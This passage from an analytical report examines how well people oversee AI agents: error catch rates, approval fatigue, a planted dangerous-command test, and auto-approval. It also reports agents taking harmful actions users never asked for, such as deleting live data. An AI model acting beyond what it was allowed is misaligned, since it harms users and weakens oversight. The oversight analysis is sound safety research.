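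These interviews describe what developers do but don't measure how many errors they miss as a result. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, and some are sensible when a mistake would do little harm. Not all the developers used the shortcuts everywhere. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly what it did. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations.

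Some participants in the experiment also handed the checking to the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues describe one who copied the instructions into the chat and asked the agent to handle unusual cases, and another who had the agent write tests and then ran them. Such tests can help if the person knows what they cover. Otherwise, the agent may omit from its tests the same requirement it omitted from its code.

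### Physicians and managers checking work in their own field

It would be reasonable to expect better results from experts who review familiar work. Two experiments give little support for this.

Some health systems use AI to draft physicians' replies to patients' online messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before replying. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not deal with the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%.

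Omissions are the hardest errors for AI reviewers to catch, perhaps because there is no wrong sentence to notice. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems transcripts of medical consultations and asked them to score clinical notes, some with a planted error. When the error was something added or altered, the systems scored the flawed note below the correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. New instructions changed how many notes the systems flagged but did not make them usefully better at finding omissions. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one helped more.

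The physicians in Biro's experiment apparently did not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The comparison is rough because there were only four flawed drafts, but it suggests that people and AI reviewers may miss different things.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, describes the other experiment. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, then gave them 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Finance managers checked budgets, and human resources managers checked job descriptions. The analysis covered the 813 who completed the task and passed an attention check.

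The researchers gave all managers in the same field the same documents, but varied whether the supposed author was an AI tool the manager had used, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Managers who thought they were checking a tool's output caught about 41% of the errors, and about 30% of the passages they flagged were not errors.

Across all managers, calling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no significant difference to how well they reviewed. But among the 23% of surveyed managers who said their organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, a score combining errors caught with the accuracy of the flags was about 16% lower when the AI was called an employee. The catch rate alone fell by 7 percentage points, from 37%. The managers also held themselves less responsible for the documents.

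Wiles gave a possible explanation in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. People blame themselves for a mistake in a spreadsheet, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve had made the mistake. However, the human employee's name did not have the same effect, so managers were not simply treating the AI like a colleague.

A manager who just became more reluctant to object would catch fewer errors, but a larger share of their objections would normally be right. In this group, that share also seems to have fallen, although the estimate is uncertain, which suggests careless reading more than reluctance to object.

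BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but does not mention that the effect appeared in only one group. If that group made up 23% of the managers analysed, it contained about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each of the three labels. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the result. Still, another experiment needs to confirm the difference, because the group was small and there was no effect overall. For most organisations, the more important finding is that experienced managers missed more than half of the errors whatever the label.

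### From the experiment to the job

Reviewers may catch more errors in ordinary work than participants did in these studies. A physician knows many of the patients who write, and a finance manager knows last year's budget. In the studies, missed errors harmed nobody, and one programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. The managers also had only four minutes per document on average.

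These catch rates may also be higher than they would be at work. Participants knew researchers were studying them, and they were given far more errors than a good agent would make. Four of the physicians' 18 drafts were wrong, as were four of the last seven emissions figures and all five of the managers' documents. If reviewers look less carefully when errors are rare, as Lijo's model of checking implies they should, they will catch a smaller share of them.

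In real use, unlike in the simulation, people can also ignore the AI. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 healthcare professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of AI drafts. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live trials nearly always had to edit the drafts they did use. Errors in unused drafts don't reach patients, so the physicians' catch rate in the simulation does not show how many errors reach them.

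How often physicians edit AI drafts doesn't show how often they catch errors. AI drafts tend to be longer than physicians' own replies, so a physician may shorten one and leave a wrong dose in it. Correcting an AI reply may also take longer than writing one, according to a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). A busy physician therefore has good reason to ignore the draft or to send it after a quick look.

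The experiments are therefore better at showing which errors people miss than at predicting a particular organisation's catch rate. But they do show that an organisation can't safely assume its reviewers will have a high catch rate just because they are experts.

### What a catch depends on

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article about AI in software security, gives a framework of conditions that human review has to meet, with a way to check each. It reports no new experiment. Five of the conditions apply to almost any review: the reviewer must be able to do the task, have enough time, see the relevant evidence, form a judgement before seeing the agent's answer, and have the power to stop the output. The evidence for these five varies widely.

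**Competence to do the task unaided.** In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and only seven were advanced, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the pattern fits the emissions experiment, where people did worst on the figures that required understanding. This is moderately good evidence that competence helps reviewers catch errors, though the physicians and managers show that it is not enough.

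The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the defect, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it. In the emissions experiment, time spent had no simple correlation with accuracy, but people who took longer did better once the researchers accounted for their other characteristics. They also raised more false alarms. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work by Rastogi and colleagues, which found that people rely more on an AI's initial suggestion when time is short. Reviewers must start to miss errors when they have too little time, but none of the four experiments gave some reviewers more time than others, so they cannot show how little is too little.

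**Access to the evidence** is the condition with the strongest support. Programmers fixed the silent defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they had run a test that exposed it, and in 2 of the 36 where they had not. The people who ran the right test may also have been better programmers, so the test may not explain the whole difference. But visible failures, which the researchers assigned at random, led to the same conclusion, because nearly everyone can act on an error once something points to it. Review also works well when the reviewer can check the AI's work by comparing two things in front of them. In the emissions experiment, crowd workers with no special training caught about four in five of the errors that they could find by comparing the AI's figure with the table on the same screen.

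**A judgement formed before seeing the agent's answer.** Ghanem explains why this might matter with a model of errors that are hard for both agent and reviewer. Let b(x) be the chance that the agent gets task x wrong, and t(x) the chance that the reviewer would miss that error. Averaged over all tasks:

escaped error rate = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance between the agent's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate is positive if both tend to be higher on the same tasks. Suppose half of the invoices are easy and half are hard. The agent is wrong on 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, an average of 10%. The reviewer misses 5% of errors on easy invoices and 35% on hard ones, an average of 20%. Multiplying the averages gives an escaped error rate of 2%, but the true rate is 3.2%, because most of the agent's errors are on the hard invoices, where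 the reviewer misses a larger share. The reviewer therefore catches 68% of the agent's errors, rather than the 80% that the average miss rate suggests.

Ghanem expects this overlap to grow when reviewers read the agent's answer first, because they may adopt its assumptions, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. Ghanem cites two studies that support it indirectly. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to think about the problem before seeing the advice. In a study by Perry and colleagues, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure, but they were writing code rather than reviewing it.

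In OpenAI's GDPval study, experts took nearly four times as long to do a task as to assess a finished one, so a reviewer who worked out every answer first would lose most of the time that the agent saved. A reviewer can save time by deciding beforehand only what requirements a correct answer must meet. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the instructions required the code to ignore capital letters, but one participant noticed that the supplied example never tested this. The participant tested it, and the code failed.

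**Authority to reject.** Reviewers who cannot reject work can find errors but cannot stop them, so this condition hardly needs an experiment. None of the four studies tested it, because all participants were free to object. Two of them provide good evidence that people use this power less when doing so takes extra work or could lose them money. The emissions reviewers objected less when they had to supply the right figure. In the study by Wiles and colleagues, 98% of managers in the comparison group asked for another review of their documents when it was free, but only 45% did when they could lose money by asking unnecessarily.

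Rejecting an output at work may mean spending an hour redoing it, missing a deadline or arguing with the colleague who set up the agent. A reviewer with full formal authority may still approve doubtful work to avoid this. Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the agent with how often it is known to be wrong. This comparison requires a fairly long record. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 50 outputs contain no errors, leaving a careful reviewer nothing to reject. For 500 outputs, that chance is below 1%, so a reviewer who has never objected is almost certainly either missing errors or letting them through.

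## How attention falls when people approve one request after another

In the experiments on catch rates, most reviewers checked only a few outputs, and many of those were wrong. People who approve a coding agent's actions one by one are in the opposite situation. With manual approval, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. This was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace it with an automated check on several of its plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a developer using manual approval makes dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, most of them probably about safe, routine commands. People then tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let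 the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

Psychologists studied similar problems long before AI agents existed. They found that people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, and that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

### Detection over a long watch

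During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay searching for German submarines. Although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard, they missed more signals as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He built the Clock Test, in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

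Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the fall. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers become more reluctant to report a signal, while Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they become less able to tell signals from everything else. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found some loss of ability in most of the 138 experimental conditions it covered. But Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that people in many modern experiments raise hardly any false alarms. If they become more reluctant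 to report a signal, their catch rate falls but their false alarm rate can hardly fall any further, so the sensitivity formula, which compares the two rates, shows a loss of ability even though there was none.

A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while, perhaps because they are daydreaming. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a method that separates such lapses from the other two causes, and found evidence of all three. Other researchers applied the method to data from a much larger study and found lapses but no loss of ability.

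These experiments are an imperfect guide to permission prompts, because most of them used signals that lasted only a moment. A prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain visible. But people can still have a lapse of attention in front of a prompt and approve it without reading it.

### When errors are rare

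The other finding, the low-prevalence effect, fits the approval of requests better. In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people searched for targets in images a little like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that images in screening tasks stay in view until the person moves on, unlike the brief signals in vigilance experiments.

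Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment in 2007 but let half the participants press a key to reverse the answer they had just given. The twenty young adults each judged 1,400 images, looking for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections allowed | Sensitivity, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
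|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 10% |

The sensitivity column uses the group's average rates in the formula for telling wrong from right. Sensitivity hardly changes, although people missed three times as many tools when tools were rare. They could still distinguish the images about as well, but were much less willing to say that a tool was there.

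Raising the threshold in this way can be sensible. Suppose a share p of outputs is wrong. According to signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to keep total costs down should object only if the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one:

threshold = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a missed error)

If a missed error and a false alarm do equal harm, the threshold is 1 when half of the outputs are wrong and 99 when 1% are. If a missed error does 99 times as much harm, the threshold at a 1% error rate falls back to 1. People may adjust to how rare errors are without adjusting enough to how much damage each one does.

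Fleck and Mitroff suggest instead that people who missed a tool had often noticed it, but too late to stop themselves pressing the usual key. The people who could correct themselves initially missed about as many tools as the others, but then reversed many of their wrong answers. After corrections, the remaining differences in miss rates were not statistically significant, though with only ten people the experiment could easily have failed to detect a smaller effect. Corrections also help only if there is still time to make them. A developer who realises just after approving a command that it deletes a database may be unable to undo the deletion.

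The evidence from real jobs is mixed. Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that the rarity of disease did not significantly affect how accurately people read medical images. Fleck and Mitroff suggest this is because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while people in their own experiment answered in under three seconds on average. But a later study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did find an effect. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, breast cancer specialists missed 30% of cancers in their ordinary clinical work and 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common.

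Extremely rare targets may be even harder to spot. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so their expectations may not explain the whole difference.

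*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which may mean that some weak results were never published, and because more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

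The effect was stronger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, and in some experiments it disappeared without this feedback. Someone who approves an agent's commands gets rough feedback of this kind, because nearly every approved command runs without visible trouble. An invoice reviewer may not learn for months whether an approval was right, so the threshold might rise less.

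### One dangerous command among harmless ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

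Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, which uses an automated classifier to decide whether an agent's action can go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well however long the session had lasted. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. Willison, a software developer, points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

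Approval fatigue seems to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may already have been in the habit of approving everything in their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

Lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats. Players missed a third of all threats, but only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on a computer. The players had chosen to play and knew they were looking for threats, and the game used different commands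 from Anthropic, so the difference between the two catch rates does not measure fatigue. But the game does show that many people can recognise a destructive command if they are looking for one.

The experiment also does not show whether testers had lost the ability to spot danger, raised their threshold for objecting or stopped reading. To tell the first two apart, Anthropic would have had to report how often testers rejected harmless commands. The same 13.6% could come from people who read every prompt but object only to the most alarming, or from people who read about one prompt in seven and recognise nearly all the danger in those they read. Training might help people who read the prompts but misjudge them, though it would do little for people who do not read them.

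The fall over a session also doesn't prove that more prompts cause people to catch less. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Only testers with long sessions could reach 50 prompts, and they may have been the ones who clicked fastest or had the hardest tasks, and may also have been in a hurry to finish. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If the vendor chose the moment at random and all sessions were long enough, the comparison would be much stronger.

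Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the results, which it published in an announcement that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. It promoted auto mode there as a way to get more work done. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, and only a very large bias could produce a gap as wide as 13.6% to 89%. But Anthropic decided what to test, and auto mode is designed to block this sort of destructive action. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. The announcement gives no false alarm rate for the classifier in the experiment, although in the earlier test the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

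Developers might do better or worse on their own code. They would have something to lose, and they would know which files and databases mattered. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and every one of them got a dangerous command within a single session. At work, months might pass without one, so people would have even less reason to expect it.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

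Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article, and takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. Many may well do so, but the rate alone is not evidence of it. If 1% of commands deserved to be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts and someone who never read them could approve 100%, both more than real users approve. The rise from 93% to 97% could have happened because users pay less attention or because newer models make fewer bad requests.

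Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they do not simply approve whatever the agent puts in front of them. The gap does not mean that they are 13 times as good at finding errors in plans, because a user may reject a safe plan when another approach would be simpler, or when the plan makes them realise that they wanted something else. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans contained a mistake, or how many bad plans users accepted.

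Plans and commands differ in other ways that could affect attention. A plan usually covers a whole piece of work, so developers see far fewer plans than commands, and each plan gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes plans and previews of file changes as the most informative forms of request, and a raw single-line command as one of the least. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to vary the number of requests and the information in each request separately.

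Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't explain it clearly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents that harmed users' files. Problems with user review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the user was approving, and a few reports involved both problems. In one case, the agent asked to run a file called setup.py. That sounds routine, but approving it allowed any code in the file to run, and reading the prompt more carefully would not have shown the user what that code did.

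### Harm in real sessions

The experiment used fake commands, so from May to June 2026 Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the harm scale, 0 meant a reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

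In 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took an action that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. The gap remained at every level of harm Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they do not show which way of working is safer overall. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, and 63 of each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the risk was identical. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report the total number of sessions of each kind and how many it flagged.

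The users also chose whether to approve commands manually. A developer about to change a live database might switch to manual approval because the work is dangerous, and manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if review prevented many of them. Manual approval also does not mean that a person saw every command, since many users have given the agent standing permission for some. The comparison is useful because the harm was real, but it is much weaker evidence about human attention than the experiment.

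### What a 13.6% catch rate would allow

Review as weak as the testers' gives an organisation almost no reason to tolerate a less reliable agent. The highest agent error rate an organisation can accept is t/(1 − d), where t is its error tolerance and d is the catch rate. With a tolerance of 2%, the limit is 2% without review, 2.3% at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, and 2.1% at the 5% catch rate of the longest sessions.

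But the 13.6% catch rate is for one kind of error in one kind of review. The testers saw short requests that interrupted other work, and approving was the quickest way to continue. Someone who reviews a finished document has different information, usually more time, and no interrupted task to return to. Catch rates in such reviews can be far higher, as they were when people could check emissions figures against a table on the same screen.

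Invoice review could resemble either situation. A reviewer who compares each entry with the original invoice is doing much the same task as the people who checked figures against a table. But if the reviewer has to approve 200 entries in a row, nearly all of them correct, and one click brings up the next, the work is closer to answering permission prompts. The company would have to measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch, preferably at several points in a session.

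A 2% tolerance also makes little sense for dangerous commands, because it would mean accepting that one in every 50 commands an agent runs could destroy something. Suppose instead that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that 100 developers each answer 100 requests a day. The organisation would face about one dangerous request a day. If its developers caught 13.6% of these, they would stop roughly one a week and approve the rest.

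Despite these results, Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes that Claude makes to live infrastructure. Its earlier article said that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who was carefully approving every action. That advice is consistent with the experiment only if careful reviewers catch far more than the testers did. An engineer who knows that a particular change is risky and sets aside time to read it probably does, but Anthropic did not test that kind of review.

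## How review thins out over months and years

An engineer who reads every risky change carefully this month may not do so next year. Attention can fall within a single session, but other causes of weaker review take months to develop. People let an agent do more without asking them first, it produces more than they have time to check, and they may lose the skills they need to recognise its mistakes.

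### Permission widens

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed data on how people loosen their control over agents. It analyses the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, chose full auto-approval, where the agent never stops to ask for permission, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

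Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions behind them. Anthropic defined a turn as lasting from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

The longest turns also grew longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that people were giving the agent more freedom for reasons other than its growing ability.

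These figures don't show how much any one person changed. The comparison by experience covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, and some people may have switched to auto-approval because they had learned where the setting was.

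Anthropic's own staff show a similar pattern. From August to December 2025, the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

By June 2026, many users no longer saw some permission requests. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written at least one allow-rule for Bash, the program through which the agent runs commands. An allow-rule gives the agent standing permission to run every command of a certain form. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

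Most of these rules are very broad. Five percent of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so this permission is almost as broad. These two groups make up nearly everyone who had written a rule.

Someone who approves a command without reading it can still read the next one, but a standing approval rule lets later requests through without showing them, and it stays in force when the work becomes more dangerous. Such rules also make approval statistics harder to interpret, because the 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users still see.

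Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check on commands, ignores these very broad rules. A developer who had allowed every Python program may therefore have more commands checked after switching to auto mode, though by a classifier rather than a person. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were driving its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

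People also seem to be less involved in complicated work. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because a Claude model classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people tend to stop doing it on long tasks, where an early mistake can affect more of the later steps.

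*AI Agent Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Jellyfish Research, found a steeper pattern in data from its customers' use of Claude Code. The company sells tools for measuring engineering work. The analysis rated supervision as low if a person was active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the longest. Some of this gap follows from the definition. If a developer spends two minutes writing instructions and the agent then works for 90, supervision is low even if the developer spends the next day reading the result. The data show how little people do while an agent works, but they don't include any review of the finished code.

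### Output outgrows the reviewers

Reviewers can read everything afterwards only if they have the time. Suppose it takes three minutes to review an invoice carefully. Two reviewers with 30 hours each a week can then check the invoice company's 1,000 weekly invoices, which takes 50 hours. The agent works well, so managers start using it in the company's other offices, and the number of invoices triples. Careful review would now take 150 hours a week, but the reviewers still have only 60.

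They could check a random 40% of the invoices as carefully as before, or spend 1.2 minutes on every invoice. The table assumes that the agent is wrong 10% of the time and that three minutes of checking catch 80% of errors. For the quick checks, it uses Lijo's formula for how the catch rate rises with time spent checking.

| | Errors the agent makes per week | Errors reviewers correct | Errors that escape |
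|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invoices, all checked carefully | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 3,000 invoices, 40% checked carefully | 300 | 96 | 204 |
| 3,000 invoices, all checked quickly | 300 | 142 | 158 |

The number of invoices triples, but escaped errors rise about eightfold with quick checks and tenfold with partial ones. Reviewers correct more errors than before in both cases, so a manager who counted only corrections would think review was improving. To get back to 20 escaped errors a week with quick checks, the company would need an agent that was wrong only 1.3% of the time.

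Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If the load V × L grows by a fraction g each year and C stays the same, reviewers run out of time after ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years, where s is the initial value of C/(V × L).

Suppose the invoice company expands more gradually, and its review load grows by 30% a year from the original 50 hours. Its two reviewers would run out of time after about eight months. Doubling the number of reviewers would provide enough capacity for another 2.6 years. If the company instead added capacity steadily, at one extra reviewer a year, the load would still exceed it after about six years, because the load would grow by a larger amount each year while hiring stayed constant. If the load grew by 15% a year instead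 of 30%, the original two reviewers could keep up for about 16 months.

Naito did not fit the model to data, and developed the argument for institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how much people submit. An employer controls how much work its agent does, so it can avoid the overload by assigning less, though that means giving up output that costs almost nothing to produce. It can also hire reviewers in proportion to the agent's output, but this uses up much of the saving that made the agent attractive.

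New Zealand researchers Tate and Yang heard about this pressure at an industry panel. Their paper, *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, reports that drafting a document used to be about 80% of the work and reviewing it 20%, and that generative AI has reversed these shares. Someone without expertise in a subject can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then needs hours to correct it.

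This reversal can happen even if each document takes no longer to review. If writing a report once took eight hours and reviewing it took two, the reviewer did 20% of the work. If an AI tool cuts the writing to half an hour and review still takes two hours, the reviewer does 80%. The reviewer's load grows because colleagues can now write many more reports and some colleagues lack the knowledge to correct their own drafts. Tate and Yang say that reviewers sometimes "let it go" when they cannot keep up.

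Patent examination offers better evidence of what happens when review time shrinks. When patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. Research that Naito cites found that they then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid on average. Their greater experience should have improved their decisions, so the loss of time seems to have outweighed it. The examiners were reviewing applications from people, not AI agents, but they faced a similar choice between reading less and falling behind.

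### Code review at an AI developer

Anthropic is an extreme case of output growing faster than the number of people who can check it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

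Anthropic's stock market prospectus of October 2026 gives higher figures. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of September's code contributions and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Montoro notes that the company does not define a contribution. Part of the increase from 8 times to 45 times may therefore come from a different way of counting. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

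The quantity of code matters for review, however. An engineer who spent one hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read the same share at the same speed at the second-quarter level, and 45 hours a day at the level in the prospectus. Hiring more engineers who worked the same way would not help, because each would add as much new code as the others. Some of the extra code may be simple or temporary and need little reading, but engineers cannot be reading all of it the way they read code in 2024.

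Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer to check each proposed code change for defects before it enters the codebase. When the company ran this tool on its past code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool adds something to human review. But the result does not show how well Claude spots mistakes in code that another copy of Claude wrote. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

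The Jellyfish data suggest how much code a reviewer at an ordinary company may have to read. Long turns with little supervision added a net average of about 11,800 lines of code, compared with about 1,000 for those with close supervision. At 500 lines an hour, an engineer would need about three working days to read the larger amount. The difference does not prove that supervision reduces output, because people may supervise more closely when a task needs small, delicate changes. Jellyfish also did not measure whether anyone read the code before using it.

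### Skill fades

Extra time does not help reviewers who can no longer recognise a mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation in factories and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely do the work themselves lose practice at it and lose track of what the machine is doing. When the machine fails, they face an unusual problem at the time they are least prepared for it.

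The same could happen to people who review an agent's work. An accountant who has coded thousands of invoices by hand knows which suppliers send confusing ones. After a few years of approving an agent's entries, they may forget this, and a new colleague may never learn it. Software engineers at Anthropic describe early signs of this. One had not written any code for about five months, and another said that on days when everything breaks, they realise they have lost track of what they have been doing.

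Researchers have measured two related effects. Experienced people may get worse at a task they used to do well, and beginners who work with AI may not learn it properly. Bauer (2026) distinguishes the two effects in *Insuring the Fallback*, and the evidence for them comes from different kinds of study.

**Loss of skill among experts.** Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

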